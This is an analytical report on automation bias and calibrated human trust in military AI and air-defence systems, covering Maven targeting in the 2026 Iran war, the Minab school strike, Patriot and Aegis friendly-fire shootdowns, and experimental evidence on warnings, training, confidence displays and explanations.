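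If these percentages are the share of real tanks that each found, they leave out false alarms. For example, if an area contains 20 tanks and 2,000 other vehicles, and the system wrongly labels 1 per cent of the other vehicles as tanks, it will find 12 tanks and raise 20 false alarms, so 38 per cent of its "tank" labels will be right. In snow it will find six tanks, and if the number of false alarms stays the same, 23 per cent of the labels will be right.

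A system that is worse than the analysts can still help them. If Maven and the analysts miss different tanks independently, the share that at least one of them finds is:

1 − (0.40 × 0.16) = 0.94

That is ten more tanks in every hundred than the analysts would find alone. But Skitka's students watched their instruments less closely when they had a computer aid. If analysts with Maven relaxed and found only 60 per cent of tanks themselves, the pair would find 84 per cent, no more than analysts working without Maven.

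The test is also old, and computer vision has improved greatly since then. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can search large datasets faster than any analyst working alone, and often more accurately, but the written statement includes no accuracy figures.

Stanley gives figures for speed, but they are hard to reconcile. Stanley writes in one place that Maven and a second data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. These figures presumably describe different steps, and neither measures how many targets were correct.

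The best-known staffing figure comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Kahn and colleagues write that 20 people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that Maven cut the time needed by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 is 100 times 20, this could be the same gain reported twice. Other technology also improved over those two decades, so Maven may not account for the whole gain. The larger cell had more people who might have spotted a mistake, but also more handovers at which information could get lost.

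### Lavender and Gospel

Israel has used two AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza. Lavender proposes people, and Gospel mainly proposes buildings. Early reports said operators had only seconds to review Lavender's proposals before a strike. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated these proposals as though a human had made the decision.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they argue that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept under their rules of engagement.

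These explanations attribute the problem to different people. Suppose a system scores 10,000 people, of whom 400 are fighters. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen if a commander lowered the score needed to nominate someone as a target.

| | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| People nominated | 200 | 600 |
| Fighters among them | 180 | 330 |
| Others among them | 20 | 270 |
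| Share of nominations that are wrong | 10% | 45% |

A commander who wants more targets may choose a low cut-off knowing that it raises the error rate. An analyst who then approves the whole list may also know the error rate and be following a policy that tolerates it. If the analyst believes the rate is still 10 per cent, however, their trust is badly calibrated. Because the same people die in both cases, an investigator would need to know the cut-off, what the analysts had been told about it, and how long they spent on each person to tell which happened.

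### Maven in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. By mid-May, according to Stanley, Maven and the second data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Maven had over 50,000 users. Just Security reports that more than 1,000 targets were selected in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as the military could have processed before Maven.

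Many people can review targets at the same time, so a rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't prove that nobody checked them properly. Giving each target half an hour would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Planners may also have reviewed some of the targets before the war. It is impossible to tell from the total how long anyone spent on a particular target. Small error rates still matter at this scale, because even if 99 per cent of 13,000 targets were correct, 130 were wrong.

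Heavy use is also weak evidence of trust, because an analyst whose whole command works through Maven may have no practical alternative.

Members of Congress, including leaders of the committees responsible for oversight, have had trouble finding out more, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told the outlet he was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes. He may well be right, but his statement doesn't establish what the human checked.

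### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial US military inquiry found American forces were likely responsible. The article's sources said the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used outdated intelligence.

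Those findings were preliminary. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted in early July that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the results. On 13 July the Pentagon said its investigation was still under way. President Trump had said in June that he didn't think the missile was American.

Most reports on the cause point to people and records. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Just Security, summarising press reports of the preliminary inquiry, attributes it to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the systems holding the information were not connected.

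It is less clear whether anyone had a warning in time. Semafor writes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. Just Security's article on civilian protection cites later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, which, if correct, means at least some people had a reason to stop.

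This does not rule out a role for AI. Software can work as designed and still bring an outdated record to an approving officer sooner, leaving less time for someone to look at a recent photograph. Extra reviewers would not help much if they all consulted the same old record, just as a second Patriot battery could not provide an independent check on a false missile track if the same interference affected both radars. But no official finding made public by mid-July established that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that the pace of the campaign prevented a check. Common Dreams reported that House Democrats asked the defence secretary in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it.

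At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was probably the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission's five witnesses came from human-rights groups and research institutes, and none appeared for the Pentagon. They could explain why hurried approval is a poor safeguard but were not in a position to establish what AI did at Minab.

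### Why the record is so hard to check

A 2019 strike in Syria shows how a mistaken nomination could be recorded as a success. During the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

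Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not settle the dispute over who was in it. If the military counts the men as enemies, its records will show a useful alert and a correct decision. But if Barakat is telling the truth, the decision was a mistake, and the analysts and commanders who rely on those records are learning to trust the system because of it.

After a strike on a building or a car, the attacker may see the site only from above, and the people best able to say who was inside may be dead or not believed. The school at Minab had a public website and many young victims, so the mistake was unusually easy to recognize. Analysts also get little feedback on the targets they reject, because no strike follows that could show what was there.

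Approval rates are a poor substitute for this missing information. The table compares two hypothetical units that each receive 1,000 nominations. In the first, the system is very accurate and analysts catch every error. In the second, the system is much less accurate and analysts approve 95 per cent of both correct and incorrect nominations.

| | Careful analysts, good system | Uncritical analysts, poor system |
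|---|---|---|
| Correct nominations received | 950 | 700 |
| Correct nominations approved | 950 | 665 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 0 | 285 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

A commander who sees only the approval rate cannot tell the two units apart, and reports of mistakes may not help much. If one wrong strike in ten is discovered, the second unit will know of about 28 errors in 950 strikes. It may conclude that it is right 97 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 70 per cent. Independently checking a random sample of nominations, including rejected ones, would give a much better estimate.

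Outsiders often can't tell which strikes to examine. According to Shabibi, the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted is still classified. The US military first publicly tied particular strikes to Maven's algorithms in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in those countries, according to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm. The Iraqi government said those attacks had hit civilian sites.

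Shabibi (2026) tries to work around the secrecy by studying Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a useful answer to officials who claim such benefits, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise in deaths. The number of strikes, the places attacked or the rules for attacking could have changed during the same period. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know which strikes Maven assisted and what happened in comparable strikes without it. The military is also now less able to collect such evidence, because the Trump administration has cut the resources for civilian-harm assessments and after-action reviews, according to Just Security.

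## Whether misplaced trust explains the incidents

The Patriot and Aegis shootdowns are much better documented than AI-assisted strikes, so they are a better test of whether misplaced trust causes such failures. In each shootdown, people acted on a false belief, but that belief did not always come from the machine, and trusting the machine the right amount would not always have saved the aircraft. Researchers have also blamed the armed services, the way contractors develop software, and the job of supervising an automated weapon.

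### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that an individual operator trusts a system too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driver-assistance software. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Drivers usually learn what such software can do by using it, without being tested on it. Soldiers and sailors, by contrast, have instructors and written doctrine to teach them how far to rely on a system.

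Kahn and colleagues therefore look to organisations to explain the military cases. Patriot and Aegis give their crews nearly the same choices about what to automate, but the Army and the Navy have used them differently. By 2002 the Army had dropped its early caution about Patriot's automatic mode and made automatic engagement the default in its guidance. Kahn and colleagues call this a bias towards the system. They think the Navy has a bias towards the human, because several qualified sailors work on identifying an aircraft even when Aegis could do it.

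Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces accidents to how the software is developed. Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials settle the requirements at the start and operators try the product only near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways: contractors build confusing displays, they fail to foresee how crews will use the system, and operators discover faults when it is too late or too expensive to redesign the system. Before the Dhahran failure in 1991, for example, specialists had written a correction for the drift in Patriot's tracking, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it.

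Hawley places Patriot on the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. The system is too unreliable to leave alone, but so automated that its supervisors lose track of what it is doing and struggle to take over. He calls shootdowns like those of 2003 "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly linked that a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. If Hawley is right, crews whose trust better matched Patriot's performance would have fewer accidents but still have some.

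### What a calibrated operator could have done

One way to test whether an operator's misplaced trust explains an incident is to ask whether an operator with perfectly calibrated trust, given the same time and information, would have acted differently. The answer depends on what this operator is assumed to know. A crew's trust can match everything its instructors taught and still be wrong if someone elsewhere knew about a fault and did not pass it on.

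| Case | What the operators believed | What the system got right or wrong | Could a calibrated operator have acted differently? | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Patriot was tracking normally | Its tracking had drifted | Only if told about the drift | Software |
| Tornado, 2003 | A missile was attacking their radar | It mislabelled a friendly jet | Perhaps, if told how often the label was wrong | Organisation and software |
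| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile was coming | It tracked a missile that did not exist | Probably not by doubting the label | Normal accident |
| Vincennes, 1988 | An F-14 was descending towards them | It recorded the climb correctly, but the identity came from the crew | Yes, by checking the altitude twice | Operators' trust in colleagues, and display design |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF was working and the jets were missiles | It failed to show some friendly replies | Yes, if told about the fault | Organisation and software |

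The Tornado incident is the strongest case for over-trust in a machine, although the crew's information was poor. The lack of time may matter less than it seems, because an operator who already knows that most such warnings are false can decline to fire, even if ten seconds is too short to investigate the track. Declining is easiest in semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues, unlike Hawley, write that a person confirmed the shot in that mode in some of the 2003 incidents.

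A crew that knew exactly how unreliable Patriot's warnings were might still have fired at the Tornado. At the invented false-alarm rate of one friendly flight in 1,000, about 18 per cent of the warnings would have been right. Suppose a crew considers a missile hitting its battery five times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet. It should then fire whenever the chance of a real missile is above one in six, or about 17 per cent, so it would have had reason to shoot. Better information would have helped more than a better estimate of the system's reliability.

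Calibrated trust would have helped even less in the F/A-18 case. Nine of the ten targets that Patriot units engaged as ballistic missiles in that war were in fact ballistic missiles, so an operator had good reason to believe the label. Ding attributes the false track to Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft, and thinks developers would have struggled to find the problem beforehand. If the tactical director meant only to prepare, the director misunderstood what the order would do, and calibrated trust would not have corrected that.

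Aboard Vincennes, an officer whose trust in Aegis matched its reliability would have believed the altitude it displayed over colleagues' reports that the aircraft was descending, and there was time to look at the read-out twice. That might not have saved the airliner, because a climbing aircraft could still have been an F-14.

Whether misplaced trust explains the Gettysburg incident depends on whose knowledge counts. Some sailors aboard already knew about the IFF fault, which the watch team needed to know about.

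### How well the wider explanations hold up

The evidence for Kahn and colleagues' contrast is stronger for the Army than for the Navy. The Army's guidance dates from the year before the Patriot shootdowns and recommends the mode that Hawley blames. The Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes shot down the airliner. Its warnings about faulty equipment may have been a response to the shootdown, so they are weak evidence of what the crew had learned beforehand.

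They also write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, which would suggest that the crew disbelieved the system, but the Navy's own inquiry showed that the crew had supplied the identity themselves. The Gettysburg crew also fits the contrast poorly, because it took the absence of an IFF reply at face value even though it belonged to the service that supposedly favours human judgement.

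The services' different missions also explain part of the difference between them. Ballistic missiles leave little time for several people to discuss a track, so the Army's choice to engage them automatically did not necessarily reflect bias. Its mistake was to place the same trust in the label for anti-radiation missiles, which deserved much less.

Ding's best evidence about Aegis comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the contractor that built it. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. In the mid-1970s, he wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls screaming at a manager about it. Managers replied that space on the screen was limited, that operators could have too much to read, and that the radar's beam might make the calculation unreliable. One said that the Navy had never asked for the feature. The Navy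 reviewed RCA's written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours, and the officers who advised RCA had not operated such systems.

Jaffe told Ding this in 2023, long after the shootdown had made the missing indicator famous, so hindsight may have affected the memory. The indicator would still have made the error less likely, particularly for an operator who was reading out distances as altitudes. It would have helped Rogers less, because he usually relied on his team instead of his own read-out.

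The software explanation is less complete for Patriot. Ding blames a development process that left no room to correct the misclassifications found in tests. But the Army upgraded Patriot several times between 1988 and 2003, so developers who learned of a fault too late for one version could have corrected it in the next. They didn't, which is also a failure of the Army's priorities. Ding interviewed Hawley and relies heavily on him for the account of Patriot, so their agreement about the waterfall model should not be counted as two independent findings.

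Poor software can also lead people to trust automation too little. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain did not understand some functions of its new navigation system and got used to running it in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. In August 2017 the crew lost track of which station was controlling the propellers, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker. The collision killed ten sailors. The captain's caution was understandable given the poor manuals and confusing display, but it made the ship less safe.

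As a contrast, Ding describes flight-planning software that an Air Force team developed with constant help from its users. When the software had problems during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the team fixed them within 12 hours. This is encouraging, but planning flights is very different from identifying an aircraft in seconds, and one success can't show that working closely with users prevents accidents.

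Hawley's explanation, which rests on the operator's role as a supervisor, fits Patriot much better than Aegis. Patriot crews may have watched for long hours before a sudden alarm, but the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg were busy fighting. On Vincennes, people misidentified the aircraft and authorised the missiles themselves. Moving operators from supervision back to direct control would therefore not remove the danger.

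The idea of a normal accident is also hard to test, because nearly any accident in a complicated system can fit it. It can't be used to predict whether Patriot will shoot down one friendly jet in 20,000 flights or one in a million. Hawley names over-reliance on automation as a major contributor to the shootdowns and doesn't treat them as inevitable. He asks for longer training, crews that learn by experience when to trust the system, and designs that can change during development.

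He also points to "high-reliability organisations", which manage dangerous technology with few accidents because their members stay wary and look for small faults before they grow. Researchers often cite the flight decks of American aircraft carriers as an example. That safety culture evidently did not spread to Gettysburg, which was guarding one of those carriers when it fired at the carrier's jets. Gettysburg's sailors had not properly reported the IFF faults.

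### Why shootdowns are a poor sample

Researchers study these cases because they ended badly, which may exaggerate the role of over-trust. In 2003, Patriot units acted on the system's label in all 11 of their engagements, and nine of those labels were right. Because crews also trusted the system in the successful engagements, trust alone can't explain why the other two went wrong.

The public record leaves out cases in which the system was wrong and the crew held fire. If Patriot produced 50 false warnings during the war and crews rejected 48, they caught 96 per cent of them. If it produced only the two that led to shootdowns, crews caught none. The public record would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether Hawley is right that people supervise such systems badly. Laboratory experiments are better evidence for that claim.

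With so few cases, the way researchers count them also matters. Ding gives Patriot three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, while Hawley counts two in 11, or 18 per cent. In Ding's third incident, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The incident belongs in a study of confusion between friendly forces, but Patriot did not fire, so it should not count towards the share of Patriot's shots that hit friendly forces.

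Hindsight also makes the incidents hard to judge. Investigators know that the track was an airliner or a friendly jet, so every clue pointing that way seems obvious. If the same crew had held fire and a real missile had killed them, another board might have called the delay negligent. Evidence gathered before an accident is therefore more trustworthy. Ding found an example in a General Accounting Office study of weapons testing, for which auditors finished their interviews in March 1988, about three months before the airliner was shot down. The study found that Aegis crews could often work out when a test attack would come and from which direction, partly because other aircraft left the area first. Good results in such tests would have been weak evidence of how a crew would perform on a confusing morning in the Persian Gulf.

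How far back investigators look also affects whom they blame. Ding notes that the Navy's 153-page report on Vincennes names Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. An expert on military accident inquiries told Ding that boards tend to avoid questions of design because their members, usually operators themselves, don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. But the Vincennes investigators recommended display changes, and the RAF's board criticised Patriot's classification criteria. When the Army's research laboratory studied the 2003 shootdowns, it began with operators' alertness, then widened its work to cover 20 years of Patriot's history, and ended by warning against blaming operators too much.

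### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. EurAsian Times reported that several analysts suspected a Patriot battery. New Lines Magazine soon described the incident as a warning about AI systems and cited the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but acknowledged that the cause might not be known for some time.

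Within two days, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains why this was plausible. Video showed one F-15E flying straight and level before a fairly small explosion, which would fit a heat-seeking missile that its crew had no equipment to detect. Another video, described in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, seemed to show aircraft fighting at close range, though nobody had confirmed it was genuine.

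The claim that Patriot missiles were responsible persisted anyway. On 24 March President Trump said that the Kuwaitis had fired Patriots (The Independent, *Trump shrugs off Kuwait shooting down US planes with American patriot missiles*, 2026). Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reported that Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that their own air raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting. It also noted that the account of a single Kuwaiti fighter remained uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which covers losses into September, lists only "friendly fire over Kuwait". CENTCOM does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation.

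If a fighter pilot did fire, the incident is not evidence about Patriot crews. It might still involve misplaced trust, such as trust in a faulty IFF reading, but nobody has published what the pilot saw or what the cockpit displayed. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and The Aviationist points out that Western procedures normally require a pilot to identify a target by eye if other methods fail. Pilot error, poor coordination between allies and faulty equipment all remain possible causes.

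First reports can also wrongly clear a system of blame. After an explosion injured dozens of civilians in Bahrain on 9 March, Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone, according to a Reuters report archived by Airwars. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood, and that its explosion had probably caused most of the damage. Even if they are right, their findings don't show whether anyone had trusted Patriot too much.

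The war's latest friendly-fire loss came on 4 December, when an American pilot ejected from an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that another American aircraft had wrongly targeted the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Two days later, it was still unclear whether anything had hit the F-16.

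## Methods for bringing trust into line with performance

The easiest way to make operators more careful is to warn them that the computer can be wrong. A general warning makes people reject more advice, including some correct advice. Whether the warning reduces errors overall depends on how good the advice is.

### What a warning gains and loses

This example uses invented numbers. In 1,000 cases with only two possible answers, an advisor contradicts an operator's first answer, and the advisor is right in 800 of them. Before a warning, operators accept 90 per cent of the right advice and 60 per cent of the wrong advice. After the warning, they accept 80 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice.

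| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 720 | 640 |
| Right advice rejected | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 120 | 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 80 | 120 |
| Final answers that are right | 800 (80%) | 760 (76%) |

The warning prevents 40 commission errors but leads operators to reject correct advice 80 more times, so accuracy falls by four percentage points. A researcher who counted only commission errors would report that the warning reduced them by a third.

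If p is the share of these disagreements in which the advisor is right, a warning raises accuracy only when:

(1 − p) × (fall in acceptance of wrong advice) > p × (fall in acceptance of right advice)

The warning reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points and of right advice by 10, so it helps only if less than two-thirds of the advice is right. The same warning therefore does more harm as AI advisors improve. It could still be worth giving if accepting wrong advice is more than twice as bad as rejecting right advice, which is plausible when accepting means firing at an aircraft.

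To accept wrong advice less often and reject correct advice less often, operators need to know which advice is doubtful. For example, if a display marks 200 of the 1,000 cases as doubtful and the advice is wrong in 140 of them, operators who reject the marked advice and accept the rest will reject 60 correct recommendations and accept 60 wrong ones. Their accuracy will rise to 88 per cent.

### Training with a system that fails

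Operators who have only seen a system succeed have had no practice at catching its failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Instructors can keep crews alert by making a simulator fail, although no armed force would make the weapon itself less reliable for this purpose.

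*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check an aid more after experiencing its failures in training. The 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A computer aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check its diagnosis against the system's readings before acting. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid might fail. The first group later checked more of the readings. Checking was still often incomplete, and the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least. Because there were so few participants, the experiment is better evidence that the training changed checking than that it prevented errors.

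The benefit may also be limited to the kind of failure that trainees have seen. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The automatic system worked perfectly for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another and failed to detect them for a third. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered a wrong diagnosis. The groups' levels of trust differed after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

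Instructors of Patriot crews began using incidents like those of 2003 in their teaching. But a crew that has practised recognising a jet mislabelled as a missile may be no better at recognising a missile track that corresponds to no real object.

This kind of training need not make operators reject more correct advice, because an operator who checks a correct diagnosis will usually confirm it. However, checking takes time. Trainees may also expect the real system to fail as often as it did in the simulator, so instructors who add many failures for practice need to explain how rare failures are in real use.

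Commanders can also decide in advance when operators should defer to the machine. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the best angle for the climb, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop but watch closely.

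Kahn argues that armed forces could manage automation bias better than companies do because they control their users' training and rules. That control is an advantage, but it helps only if the people who write the training and rules know where the system fails. The US Army used the same control to teach Patriot crews to trust the system without question.

### Showing confidence case by case

An operator who knows only that a system is right 80 per cent of the time can't tell which advice to reject. Showing the system's confidence in each case is meant to solve this problem.

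The best-known test with professionals is McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses, so a wrong diagnosis can lead a pilot to worsen the problem. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

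Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. A pilot could stall after following wrong advice or after rejecting correct advice, so the drop in stalls suggests that pilots improved overall rather than trading one error for the other.

The benefit of showing operators a system's confidence depends on whether the confidence figures are accurate. If a system is right in only 60 per cent of the cases it marks as 90 per cent certain, the display will encourage commission errors. Li, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate figures in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024). Participants found the inaccuracy hard to detect, so they relied on the AI less appropriately.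 In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate the figures were. This helped them notice the problem, but they then rejected too much of the AI's advice, and their decisions were no better overall.

Li, Yang and colleagues found another side effect in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025). People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence, and this lasted after the AI had stopped helping them. The effect was weaker when they learned immediately whether each decision was right, but many analysts who approve targets never get that feedback. Operators who use a very confident system may therefore become surer of their own judgement without getting better at the task.

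Military users face a further difficulty because the right confidence figure depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrate an aircraft classifier on test data in which half the aircraft are hostile, and its 90 per cent readings are accurate there. In an area where one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, the same reading from the same classifier would mean only about an 8 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile. Somebody has to correct the figure for the airspace where the unit is operating.

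Telling operators how reliable a system is in general can help them judge when to rely on it. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested an aid that labelled figures in simulated combat as "friend" or "unknown". Participants used the "unknown" label more appropriately when they had been told how reliable it was. Patriot crews in 2003 could have used a similar figure for how often an aircraft that sent no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply was actually hostile.

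### Making operators judge first

People who see advice before studying a case may look mainly for evidence that supports it. One remedy is to withhold the advice until they have recorded their own answer.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in animals' X-rays with the help of an AI tool. The radiologists either saw the AI's findings from the start or recorded a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not make them slower.

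This is much the same trade-off as in the warning example. People who commit to an answer seem to defend it, so they resist good advice as well as bad. The method is therefore most useful to skilled operators with a mediocre advisor, and could do harm when the advisor is clearly better than the operator.

Operators who give their own answer before hearing the machine's may still defer to it. Participants in the simulated drone strikes answered first but still changed their answer in most disagreements with the robot. They had little confidence in what they remembered, so they had little reason to stick to their first answer.

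Systems can also be designed to make people think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs in an experiment with 199 people, including making participants wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simply showing an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Soldiers who dislike such a safeguard and are short of time may get around it, for example by entering any answer to make the advice appear.

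Recording a first judgement lets an armed force see when operators disagreed with the machine and which was right. Approval rates alone can't show this.

### Explaining the advice

Explanations are meant to help people judge advice by the reasons behind it, but they often make all advice more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), with people who judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law-school admissions test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

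This reduces algorithm aversion and increases automation bias, the reverse of what happened to the radiologists. Those AI systems are now old, but better-written explanations would not obviously solve the problem, because a fluent explanation of a wrong answer could be more persuasive than a clumsy one.

Explanations work better when people can easily use them to check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, mostly using mazes that participants solved with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when using them to check the AI's answer took much less effort than solving the maze alone. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer paid more.

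The date of each record and a recent photograph of the site would probably help an analyst review a proposed target more than a paragraph of reasons would. The analyst can check the record against the photograph, but can judge the paragraph only by how convincing it is. The reported problem in the school strike in Minab was outdated information, and a well-written argument based on the same information would not have exposed it.

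Broad reviews give little reason to expect much from explanations or confidence figures by themselves. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed this. The average covers good and bad designs, so it doesn't contradict the result with the pilots, but it suggests that a system with either feature still needs to be tested with the people who will use it.

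### Showing which sensors have failed

Software usually calculates a confidence figure on the assumption that its input data are sound. If a receiver has stopped working, the software may treat the missing signal as evidence about the aircraft. A display of sensor health lets the operator know when to discount that evidence.

In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Helldin and colleagues tested the effect of showing drivers how well a self-driving car could drive itself. Fifty-nine Swedish drivers used a simulated car in snow, and one group saw a continuous indication of this ability. On average, that group trusted the car less than the other drivers did, but took control faster when needed. They also spent more time looking away from the road. Helldin and colleagues interpreted this as good calibration, because the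 drivers could safely do other things while the car was driving well. It would be less reassuring if the indicator failed without warning, since drivers who relied on it would be looking elsewhere.

The cruiser Gettysburg is the clearest military case for such a display. If the new watch team had seen a notice that the ship was failing to show some IFF replies, they would have known that an unanswered query meant very little. The sailors who knew about the fault had not reached the team, but a notice could have.

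The same display would have helped Patriot crews less in 2003. In the Tornado case, the fault was probably aboard the jet. The false missile track came from interference by radars that might each have passed a check of their own equipment.

Health warnings can also make operators too distrustful. If a display reports minor faults all day, operators may start to ignore it or discount a sensor that is still mostly right. A useful warning shows what has been lost, such as "about half of friendly replies are missing", so that the operator can decide how far to rely on the remaining evidence. No experiment with air-defence crews has yet established how well they would use such a figure in the seconds before a shot.

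### How the US military tries to measure calibrated trust

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to find ways to show that AI systems are trustworthy and that their users trust them appropriately. The Army's role is to develop tests for AI-enabled weapons. The soldier trials by Mezzacappa and colleagues are part of this programme.

To measure calibration, researchers need to know how reliable a soldier believed the system was, whether the soldier relied on it, and how it performed. Mezzacappa and colleagues began with soldiers' beliefs. They thought existing trust questionnaires were unsuitable because researchers had developed them mainly with civilians, or with young personnel with little operational experience. Their own questionnaire asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding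 fratricide.

In the researchers' analysis of the answers, one group of questions concerned whether the device worked and followed the plan, another concerned negligence or danger, and a third concerned how the device compared with a soldier. Only the first group comes close to measuring beliefs about performance. A soldier who knows exactly how often the robot misses may still prefer a human comrade for many other reasons. The researchers planned to revise the questionnaire.

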